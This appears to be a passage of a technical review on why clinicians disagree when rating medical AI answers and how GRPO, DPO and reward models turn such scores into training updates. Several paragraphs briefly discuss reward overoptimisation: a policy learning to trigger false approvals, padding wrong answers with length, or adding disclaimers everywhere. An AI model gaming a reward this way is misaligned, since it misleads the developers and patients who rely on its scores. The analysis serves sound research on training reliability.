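Of all the groups of criteria, physicians disagreed least about those on hedging, or how an answer expresses uncertainty (19.2%), and most about those on seeking context (30.0%). They did not disagree most where medicine itself has no settled answer, perhaps because physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can agree that an answer should admit it. If a message leaves out the patient's age or medicines, each physician has to imagine them, and two physicians may imagine different patients.

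Most of the disagreement would probably remain even if developers filled every gap they could identify, because the tags explain only about 3.4% of its variation. The result is also a correlation. A direct test would add the missing facts to the same conversations and ask physicians to mark the answers again.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues investigated why people disagreed by interviewing them. The team wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and substance use, and varied how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. In one of the least direct prompts, a user with a drinking problem mentions only bad mornings, the looks his wife gives him and an after-work routine that has become more "elaborate". GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

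The three psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, without knowing which model had written it. A 5 was always the best score, so on the two harm dimensions it meant no harm. The table gives the single-rater intraclass correlation and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Dimension | Intraclass correlation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
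| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every correlation was below 0.40, the cutoff for poor reliability in a common guideline. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, was below zero for boundaries, empathy and both harm scales.

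Jafari and colleagues stress that clinicians disagreed most about answers on the most dangerous topics. Scores for answers about suicidal thoughts deviated from the panel's average by 0.60 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference is statistically reliable but small.

In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead a person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer might drive them away. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI system cannot know. When scoring boundaries, C gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if an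 answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues argue that this disagreement is principled and that more discussion would not resolve it. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and longer sessions might only have taught them to conform. Each could explain a coherent standard, so agreement would require someone to give up a defensible view of good care. B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and the psychiatrists could only find a correct answer through discussion if one existed.

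The boundaries ratings are the best evidence for this argument, but the scale itself caused some of the disagreement. An answer scored 2 if it had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it clearly stated its role and recommended professional care when needed. The scale didn't cover answers that recommend professional care but never state their role. If the psychiatrists had answered separate yes-or-no questions about the statement and the recommendation, they would probably have agreed on what each answer contained. The principled part of their disagreement, over whether the statement was necessary, would have remained.

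The harm scores also fit the account less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. Under their rubric a high score means less harm, so C, who gave high scores, judged the answers the safest of the three. B saw the most potential for harm, and A, who put safety first, fell in between. Jafari and colleagues describe C as consistently strict and misread C's high scores as a sign that C saw more danger. The psychiatrists clearly valued different qualities, but their interview answers do not neatly predict their scores. They gave these explanations after scoring, and with only one psychiatrist for each outlook, it is impossible to tell whether the differences reflect schools of thought or personal habits.

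### Disagreement in ordinary practice

Clinicians also disagree when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies by Elmore and colleagues (2015), in which pathologists matched an expert panel's reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time. For atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous, the figure was 48%. These figures measure agreement with a panel, so they are not directly comparable with HealthBench's 77.5%. Jackson and colleagues (2017) later asked pathologists to read the same biopsy twice. For atypia, the pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

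Psychiatric diagnosis is similarly uneven. In the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, different clinicians interviewed the same patients on separate occasions. Kappa was between 0.60 and 0.79 for the most reliable of the 23 diagnoses, below 0.20 for the least reliable, and 0.28 for major depression. Those clinicians could question and watch the patient. The psychiatrists judging AI answers had only a short message and a reply, so it would have been surprising if they had agreed much better.

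*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), a Kenyan study, allows a more direct comparison because the same physicians judged answers from people and from models. Six family physicians worked in pairs and scored answers to 507 clinical scenarios on 11 dimensions. They did not agree well about either kind of answer. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for answers written by Kenyan clinicians and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models' answers. The lower figures for models may have little to do with AI as such, since the models' average scores were all above 4 out of 5 and kappa tends to fall when scores bunch together.

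### Random error or clinical outlook

If clinicians disagree because they differ in outlook, some should score consistently higher than others, mainly on particular qualities, and these gaps should remain when the same clinicians judge the same answers again. Random error alone should produce no consistent gaps, and each clinician should often change a verdict on second reading.

Random error alone cannot explain the psychiatrists' scores. Psychiatrist A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. C's scores were far below the others on boundaries and empathy but above them on harm, a pattern that a difference in outlook would produce. On correctness, B and C had almost identical averages (3.78 and 3.79), yet reliability was still poor. A difference in overall strictness therefore cannot explain any disagreement between those two about which answers were correct.

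In the HealthBench data, the physician's share of 2.4% measures only general leniency, so it doesn't rule out differences in outlook. Someone like C, who is strict on some qualities and generous on others, could look almost average by that measure. When Borgohain and Mariathas also allowed for each physician applying each criterion differently, these differences accounted for roughly 8% of the variance in verdicts. That is about three times the share for general leniency, and about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion. HealthBench's physicians therefore also differ in outlook in this sense, but modestly. The contrast with the psychiatrists may come partly from the task, because a narrow yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale for empathy.

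Most of the disagreement in HealthBench is therefore specific to the case, and it could come from either chance or stable individual judgement. Pathologists' self-contradictions on atypia suggest that chance could account for a large share. Borgohain and Mariathas think it might make up 20% to 40% of their remainder, but that guess is based on a different task. Having the same physicians repeat a few hundred judgements would give a much better estimate.

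Clinicians may also disagree because they lack facts about the person receiving the answer. Psychiatrist B described having to imagine this person for each answer, and suspected that colleagues imagined someone else. Two clinicians with the same outlook and perfect concentration could therefore still disagree.

### What a mean score would reward

If the differences between clinicians' scores are random, the mean score is a sensible reward. A small panel makes the mean noisy but does not bias it.

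If clinicians' scores differ because their outlooks differ, the mean score depends on whom the developer recruited. Suppose three clinicians score two answers to a person with panic attacks. Answer X includes a clear statement that it comes from an AI but is cold, while answer Y is warm and practical but omits the statement.

| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Clinician 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
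| Answer X | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Answer Y | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |

Two of the three clinicians prefer Y, but X has the higher mean because the third clinician feels more strongly or uses more of the scale. If someone who shared the others' view replaced the third clinician, Y would have the higher mean, 4 to 3. A panel of 30 with the same mix of outlooks would give a steadier mean, but X would still score higher.

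Jafari and colleagues object that a mean of this kind may match no clinician's judgement. That is true of the mean itself, but a reward mainly has to rank answers, and an answer that was both warm and clear about its limits might please all three clinicians. The objection is stronger when the clinicians' demands conflict. One may want an answer to send a suicidal person to emergency services immediately, while another fears that this will end a conversation that was keeping the person safe. No wording fully satisfies both, so the mean determines which answer is rewarded even though nobody has decided which clinician is right.

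A strict clinician can also affect training more than the existing scores suggest. C gave 92% of the answers a 2 on boundaries, so C's scores barely affect how those answers rank against one another. But the model keeps producing new answers during training, and some may include the reminder that C wanted. If that raised C's score from 2 to 4 and the other clinicians' scores did not change, the mean would rise by two-thirds of a point. The model could then learn to add the reminder to every answer, although A did not consider it necessary.

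Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each dimension and averaging scores only where it is adequate. Where it is not, they would ask clinicians to declare their outlook before scoring, keep the scores separate, and treat strong disagreement as a reason for caution or human review. Mwaniki and colleagues instead kept the lower score when two physicians differed by one point, and resolved larger gaps by discussion, with a third physician deciding if necessary. Keeping the lower score suits a reward meant to discourage harm, but it lets the stricter clinician decide every one-point difference.

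None of these rules supplies a fact missing from the conversation. If two clinicians disagree because one pictured a healthy 30-year-old and the other a frail 80-year-old, a third clinician would also have to guess who the patient is. The developer would do better to state the patient's age in the prompt, or to reward answers that ask for it.

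## How GRPO turns scores into training updates

GRPO converts each score, whether from the clinician panel or a reward model that imitates it, into an advantage before updating the policy. The advantage measures how far an answer scored above or below the other answers to the same question. This conversion discards much of what the clinicians recorded, removing some of their errors but magnifying others.

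### The steps of one update

For each question, the current policy writes a group of $G$ answers. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64, though medical projects often use eight or fewer. A reward model, LLM judge or program then gives each answer a score $r_i$, and the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's scores and $s$ is their standard deviation.

Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. If an answer scores badly because of one wrong dose, training makes its correct sentences less likely too, although this partly evens out when the same sentences appear in better answers. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately, which worked better on mathematics but would require a clinician panel to judge every step.

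Training then adjusts the policy to raise an objective made up of one value for each token $t$ of each answer $i$:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

The objective averages these values over each answer's tokens, then over the group and over many questions. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. Raising $\rho_{i,t}$ for an answer with a positive advantage raises the objective, so training makes the policy more likely to generate that answer again. A negative advantage makes the answer less likely.

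The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a token in an above-average answer once it has grown by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a below-average answer once it has fallen by 20%. The clip matters only when developers make several updates from the same batch. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so every ratio was still 1 and the clip had no effect.

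The last term penalises drift from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

The two probabilities are the ones the reference model and the policy give to the token. The penalty is zero when they are equal, 0.19 when the policy has doubled the token's probability and 0.31 when the policy has halved it. The penalty estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight, and Shao and colleagues used 0.04.

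### How PPO and DPO differ

PPO uses the same clipped update but compares each answer's score with the reward predicted by an additional network, the value model. Shao and colleagues point out that the value model is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. But it carries information from one group of answers to the next. If it predicts a reward of 0.6 and four new answers all score 0.9, PPO reinforces all four, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from them because their scores are equal.

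Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a value model nor a reward model. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it as turning alignment into a classification problem on preference data. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

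where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the policy raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers used in training | Written by the current policy | Written in groups by the current policy | Fixed pairs, often written by the starting model |
| What each answer is compared with | The value model's prediction | The group's average | The other answer in the pair |
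| Usual route for a panel's preferences | Through a reward model | Through a reward model or LLM judge | Directly, as the preference pairs |

DPO trains the policy directly on the panel's choices, without a reward model that might misrepresent them. But the preference pairs become outdated as the policy starts to write answers unlike any the clinicians compared. Shao and colleagues found a similar problem with a simpler method, fine-tuning on correct answers. Answers from the starting model worked about as well as new answers from the model being trained early in training, but clearly worse later. Collecting new preference pairs would require the panel to meet again.

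### Two sets of scores with the same advantages

Suppose three clinicians each approve or reject four answers, which receive 3, 2, 2 and 1 approvals. The mean is 2, so the differences from it are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1+0+0+1)/4}$, or 0.71. Now suppose a panel of ten rates four other answers from 1 to 5, and the mean scores are 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.9. The differences and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller.

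| Answer | Approvals out of three | Advantage | Mean Likert score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1.41 | 4.1 | 1.41 |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | −1.41 | 3.9 | −1.41 |

Some software calculates the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$, which changes 1.41 to 1.22 in both cases. Either way, both groups push the policy equally hard. In the first group, all the clinicians approved the best answer and two of the three rejected the worst. In the second, one extra point from one of the ten clinicians could have put the first answer ahead of the next two. If the raters were as inconsistent as Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, a gap that small would mostly be noise.

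Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that when a group has only two answers, the higher score always gets an advantage of 1 and the lower score −1, regardless of the size of the gap between them.

Minor parts of a reward can become important in the same way. *EchoSonar-R* (Taratynova, Aly and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to interpret heart ultrasound videos, using groups of eight answers and a small penalty for answers under 400 tokens. An answer of 380 tokens loses 0.05 points, on a scale where a fully correct answer earns 1. If all eight answers to a question were equally correct and only one was 20 tokens short, that answer's advantage would be about −2.65, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer.

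Many implementations, including this one, add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant would reduce the effect of trivial gaps between scores. With a constant of 0.1, the top advantages in the table would be 1.24 for the approvals and 0.59 for the Likert scores.

### What comparison within a group removes

If one clinician always scores a point higher than the others, every answer's panel mean rises by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes that increase. This works only if the same clinicians score every answer in the group, which a rotating panel does not guarantee.

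When all the answers in a group get the same score, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which Vojnovic and Yun set to zero. The scores then have no effect on the policy, whether the answers are all excellent or all dangerous, and only the penalty for drift still acts on it.

The comparison also removes any absolute standard. Suppose four answers are all unsafe and score 1, 1, 1 and 2 out of 5. The answer with a 2 gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the unanimously approved answer in the table. GRPO reinforces the best answer in a group even if no clinician would accept it. An acceptable answer can also be penalised if the others score higher. For example, a 4 grouped with three 5s gets an advantage of −1.73.

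GRPO also removes score differences between questions. A reward model can match a panel's scores closely across a whole dataset by learning which questions models usually answer well. That doesn't help GRPO, which needs the reward model to rank answers to the same question, so a validation study has to test that ranking.

### Random error in the scores

Random error does not cancel so completely, but its average effect is simple to calculate. Let $r$ be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and let $\tilde r$ be the verdict used as the reward. Suppose bad answers pass at rate $a$ and good answers fail at rate $b$, whatever else the answers contain. A bad answer then has an expected reward of $a$ and a good answer $1-b$, which one formula covers:

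$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = a + (1-a-b)\,r$$

If $\bar r$ is the true share of good answers in the group, the group's expected mean reward is $a + (1-a-b)\bar r$. Subtracting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_i - \text{mean}(\tilde r)] = (1-a-b)(r_i - \bar r)$$

The term $a$ drops out, leaving a smaller copy of the correct signal. If 20% of bad answers pass and 10% of good answers fail, 70% of the signal remains. A majority vote of three clinicians with those error rates would keep 87% if their errors were independent.

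The direction stays correct as long as $a+b$ is below 1. When $a+b$ equals 1, good and bad answers pass equally often, so the verdicts carry no information about which are good. For example, a clinician who passes 95% of answers at random has $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.05$. Two such clinicians would agree about 90% of the time, but their verdicts would give the policy no useful training signal. When $a+b$ is above 1, the reward favours bad answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, identifies the factor $1-a-b$ as the Youden index, which is also used to summarise the accuracy of diagnostic tests.

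Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor, because random verdicts change the spread of the scores. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the update shrinks overall by

$$(1-a-b)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the observed ones. With the same error rates of 20% and 10%, 70% of the update survives if half the policy's answers are good, but only 36% survives if 5% are good. Random error therefore does the most damage on questions that the policy seldom answers well.

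A weaker signal slows learning and can also lower the final result. The drift penalty keeps its full strength while the reward signal shrinks, so the policy settles closer to where it started. El Mansouri and colleagues proved this for their model of random error and tested it by flipping rewards on grade-school mathematics questions. A small model that reached 74.3% accuracy with correct rewards reached 69.4% when $a$ was 0.1 and $b$ was 0.2, and 48.4% when $a$ was 0.4 and $b$ was 0.5.

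They propose estimating both error rates and replacing each reward with $(\tilde r - a)/(1-a-b)$, which on average equals the true reward. This has no effect by itself in ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the rescaling. They therefore correct the divisor too. In a version of GRPO without that division, the correction raised the 48.4% to 56.3%. But the experiments used the same two error rates for every question, so the correction in that version only multiplied every advantage by the same constant. A weaker drift penalty, with a suitable learning rate, might have worked just as well.

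Estimating the rates also requires answers whose quality is already known. El Mansouri and colleagues made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions. A medical developer could similarly plant errors in sound advice, but would first need to establish that the advice was sound without relying on the panel's approval.

### Why errors on single answers do more harm

Random reward errors at the same rate can have different effects depending on whether they affect whole groups of answers or individual answers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short programming problems and reversed some of the test results used as rewards. When they reversed the results for whole groups, average performance stayed within about one percentage point of normal at error rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, although the margins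 of error allow for larger losses. It fell substantially at 40%. When they reversed the results for individual answers, an error rate of 10% lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863.

Reversing the scores of a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this error occurs at a rate $p$, the average update is multiplied by $1-2p$, so it shrinks but keeps its direction as long as $p < 1/2$. If the answers in a group are all equally good, they remain tied after the reversal and still produce no update.

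A scoring error on a single answer can create a false difference within a group. Suppose eight answers are all good, but each has a 10% chance of being failed by mistake, for example through a clinician's momentary lapse. In about 38% of such groups, exactly one answer fails, and GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65. Over many groups these errors push in no consistent direction, but they make the updates noisier.

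Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with PPO in which one model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the simple theory predicts only slower learning. Other models tolerated more reversals, so a developer can't use the theory's formula to determine a safe error rate.

### Errors tied to a feature of the answer

The derivation assumed that errors had nothing to do with what else an answer contained. Suppose instead that clinicians give extra credit for some feature $x$, such as length, so that the observed score is $r + cx$. After subtracting the mean, the signal is

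$$(r_i - \bar r) + c\,(x_i - \bar x)$$

The second term does not average out, because it has the same direction on every question. For example, two long answers might score 4.5 and two short ones 4.0, even though all four are equally correct. The long answers then get an advantage of 1 and the short ones −1, so the whole update rewards length.

The panel in the warfarin case made this kind of error. If the clinicians who disliked the extra blood test also disliked monitoring in general, the policy would learn to omit monitoring for other patients too.

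Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In the studies they reviewed, random errors mostly slowed learning, but false approvals that a policy could learn to trigger sometimes made the policy stop improving or collapse, even when they were rare at first. The first sign of overoptimisation is a rising reward without a matching rise in quality.

### How GRPO combines preferences

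Vojnovic and Yun analysed where GRPO would eventually settle if training continued until the policy stopped changing. They compared it with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the final probability of an answer $o$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

This is a weighted geometric average of two preferences, that of the reference model and that of the reward. GRPO combines them differently:

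$$\pi(o) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{1-\big(P(o)-\bar P\big)/\beta}$$

Here $P(o)$ is the average advantage of answer $o$ when the policy's other answers fill the rest of its group, and $\bar P$ is the average of $P$ over all the policy's answers. The reward affects the formula only through advantages, so GRPO keeps very little information about the size of a preference.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each half the time. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a popular training library. If A's reward is higher by 0.02, a model trained with RLHF ends up giving A 62% of the time. A model trained with GRPO in groups of two ends up giving A 98% of the time, and the figure would be the same if A's reward were higher by 2.

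A divided panel also leads to a one-sided policy, whose answers reflect little of the disagreement. Suppose two of three clinicians prefer answer A, and one of the three, chosen at random, judges each pair of answers. A wins two-thirds of the comparisons, but under the formula for this case, the final policy chooses A 94% of the time. Even if the reference model had given A only 10% of the time, the trained policy would give it 89% of the time.

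The analysis leaves out clipping and treats each question separately, but training a real model on one question affects its answers to others. Developers may also stop training long before the policy settles. The percentages therefore show the direction of training rather than the likely result of a particular run.

Vojnovic and Yun also show that dropping the division by the standard deviation and changing the drift penalty recovers the RLHF rule. The penalty in ordinary GRPO acts like a KL divergence with the two models' roles reversed, which partly explains why GRPO's formula has no exponential.

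### The length and difficulty biases

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises both divisions in GRPO's objective. Dividing by the number of tokens spreads an answer's advantage over its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only −0.001 in an answer of 1,000. Training therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are correct. A medical model could learn to write longer answers when it is wrong, even if its clinicians had no preference about length.

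Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. The effect is easy to see in groups of eight:

| Answers that pass and fail | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | The same values without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 and −0.50 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 and −0.88 |

Contested questions have more total influence on training than almost-decided ones. Ignoring signs, the eight advantages add up to 8 in the even group and 5.3 in the lopsided one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore overstates the problem when it warns that GRPO gives most weight to almost-decided questions and very little to contested ones. But dividing by the standard deviation does triple the advantages in the lopsided group, while only doubling them in the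 even one. It also concentrates the effect on the odd answer out, which is a serious weakness if that answer failed because of one clinician's mistake.

With large groups, the division makes GRPO maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$ itself, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). Improving $p$ from 1% to 2% then raises the objective about four times as much as improving it from 50% to 51%.

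### Proposed repairs

Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". In their tests on mathematics, it kept accuracy about the same and made incorrect answers much shorter. In Dr. GRPO, each answer's advantage is $r_i - \text{mean}(r)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, apart from a constant factor, this equals the answer's score minus the average of the other answers' scores. The method therefore closely resembles an older one called REINFORCE leave-one-out.

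For the two panels in the earlier example, Dr. GRPO gives advantages of 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the approvals and 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1 for the Likert scores, so a trivial gap has a small effect. A diagram of Lin and colleagues' psychiatric training method also subtracts only the mean, turning rewards of 1, 2 and 1 into −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33. The drawback is that the choice of scale affects training. Multiplying all scores by ten makes the reward ten times stronger relative to the drift penalty. Questions with widely spread scores also dominate training, which is useful if the spread reflects a serious clinical difference, but the spread may only reflect one clinician using more of the scale.

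The advantages remain biased even without the divisions. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examines the groups that remain after discarding those in which every answer passes or every answer fails. Suppose the policy writes a good answer 10% of the time. In groups of four, every remaining group has at least one good answer, so its success rate is at least 25%. A good answer then appears to be at most 0.75 above average instead of 0.9. Rare good advice, such as a necessary blood test that most answers omit, therefore gets too little credit. On an easy question with a 90% success rate, a good answer appears to be at least 0.25 above average instead of 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this bias but doesn't remove it.

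DAPO, another variant, keeps the standard deviation but changes other parts of the objective. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO with a formula that gives every token in a group equal weight, sets separate upper and lower clipping limits, and leaves out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Equal weight per token keeps length from diluting the penalty on a long wrong answer. Leaving out tied groups saves computation, but the policy still learns nothing from four equally dangerous answers.

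Medical developers have adopted some of these changes. In *CAPO*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about medical images. Before training, they had the starting model answer each question ten times and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They kept the standard deviation and the drift penalty. Taratynova and colleagues kept the standard deviation and the division by length but dropped the drift penalty, arguing that it might restrict the policy's exploration.

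Whether it is safe to drop the penalty depends on where the reward comes from. Liu, Chen and colleagues dropped it because a program checked their model's answers, and the program's rules apply equally well however the policy changes. They note that a learned reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, so the penalty helps to keep the policy producing answers that the reward model can score reliably. A reward model trained on a few clinicians' preferences has this weakness. Taratynova and colleagues' reward may share it, because the reward for written reports depends on a trained text encoder that compares the model's wording with the original report.

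## Training a reward model on clinicians' criteria

Even one pass of GRPO training can produce more answers than a clinician panel could feasibly score. In Lin and colleagues' psychiatric study, the policy trained on 7,112 questions. If it wrote eight answers to each, or 56,896 in total, and three clinicians each spent one minute on every answer, a single pass would take about 2,845 hours of clinicians' time. One minute is probably an underestimate, as *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians took about ten minutes to evaluate one AI-written summary of a patient's records. The clinicians would also have to finish each batch before the policy could update and write the next one. In the same paper, an LLM judge evaluated a summary in 22 seconds for five cents. At that price, it could score all 56,896 answers for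 about $2,800.

Developers therefore usually train a reward model on a limited number of judgements, such as the 7,034 physician-verified preference examples in *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### Fitting scores to preference pairs

Most such reward models use the formula given earlier for the chance that a person prefers one answer to another, which is known as the Bradley-Terry model. That chance depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can also be written as $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$. With the same symbols as in DPO, training lowers the loss

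$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences.

The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to one question would change none of them. The raw score therefore can't show whether an answer is acceptable. This is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but it matters if a developer later uses the reward model as a safety check.

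How a developer records a divided panel's votes also affects the reward model's scores. If two of three clinicians prefer answer A and the developer trains on all three votes, the best fit for that pair is a gap of 0.69 between the two answers' scores, which predicts a two-thirds chance of choosing A. If the developer keeps only the panel consensus, the vote looks unanimous, and training keeps widening the gap until other pairs or a limit on training stop it.

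The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a preference depends only on each answer's own quality, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out. This assumption can fail when clinicians have different outlooks. Suppose three clinicians rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce these results, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

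Some developers build preference pairs without clinician labels. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), the preferred answer is a physician's original reply to a patient. The rejected answer comes from a small language model prompted to act as a non-expert, keep its guidance short and general, and avoid detailed differential diagnosis (weighing up the conditions that could explain the symptoms). This produces between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs at little cost. But the two sources differ in style as well as quality, so the reward model may learn to reward physicians' writing style and give high scores to wrong advice written that way.

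### Learning from a ranked group

Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RPRO*, extend the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to ranked groups. Their policy writes five chains of reasoning for each question. An LLM judge scores every chain for coverage, factual accuracy and redundancy, and the software converts the scores to values between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$p_{\text{coverage}} \times p_{\text{accuracy}} \times (1 - p_{\text{redundancy}})$$

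The values are multiplied, so a chain with very poor accuracy scores low however complete it is. Hsu and colleagues discard the worst chain and train on the other four.

There is no separate reward model. The average log-probability per token that the policy gives a chain takes the place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, and training raises the higher-ranked chain relative to the lower one in each of the six pairs. A further term gives each chain an advantage based on its rank $r_j$ among $K$ chains:

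$$a_j = (K - r_j) - \frac{K-1}{2}$$

With four chains, RPRO's advantages are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, regardless of the gaps in quality. This prevents one extreme score from dominating, but it handles ties badly. If three chains are equally good and one is worse, GRPO gives the three the same advantage, but RPRO must rank them, so one of the good chains gets a negative advantage.

Hsu and colleagues tested RPRO on a model with two billion parameters. On MedQA it scored 42.4%, compared with 38.3% for DPO and 37.1% for supervised fine-tuning. On PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, RPRO was only 0.3 percentage points ahead of DPO. All three versions used an automatic step that revised weak reasoning, and without it RPRO's MedQA score fell to 37.5%. The ranking therefore seems to help mainly when combined with the revisions. Hsu and colleagues did not have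 clinicians rank the reasoning chains, and they leave evaluation by clinical experts to future work.

### Five psychiatrists' criteria

A pairwise or ranked preference doesn't show why a clinician preferred an answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' choices between answers with the same clinicians' ratings of those answers. In 39.0% of 5,164 votes, the chosen answer was no better than the rejected one on accuracy and agreement with guidelines, though it was worse in only 2.1%. Many choices must therefore have depended on something other than accuracy and agreement with guidelines, and a reward model trained on the choices alone can't separate those other reasons from accuracy.

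Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by having five psychiatrists write explicit criteria, called the Clinical Psychiatry Thinking Strategy. Their reward model, ClinRM, scores each answer on these criteria, and their version of GRPO, ClinMPO, trains on the scores.

| Criterion | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the illness | 0 | 2 |
| Identification of symptoms | 0 | 2 |
| Interpretation of examinations | 0 | 2 |
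| Differential diagnosis | 0 | 2 |
| Treatment plan | 0 | 2 |
| Clarity and concision | −1 | 1 |
| Organisation and logical coherence | −1 | 1 |

The reward is the sum, which runs from −2 to 12. Lin and colleagues argue that this gives clinical accuracy more influence than presentation, and the clinical items account for 10 of the 14 points between the lowest and highest totals. But every row is worth two points, so fixing a rambling answer raises the reward as much as correcting an unsafe treatment plan. A clear, well-organised answer with two clinical errors scores 8, the same as a rambling, badly organised answer with none.

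GRPO can further increase the influence of presentation. If all the answers in a group have the same clinical score, whether high or low, clarity and organisation determine every advantage.

The same criteria apply to every question, whereas some other projects use case-specific rubrics. An answer about a therapist's professional duties is therefore still scored on the cause of an illness and the interpretation of examinations, which may have little to do with the question.

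### Training ClinRM without panel votes

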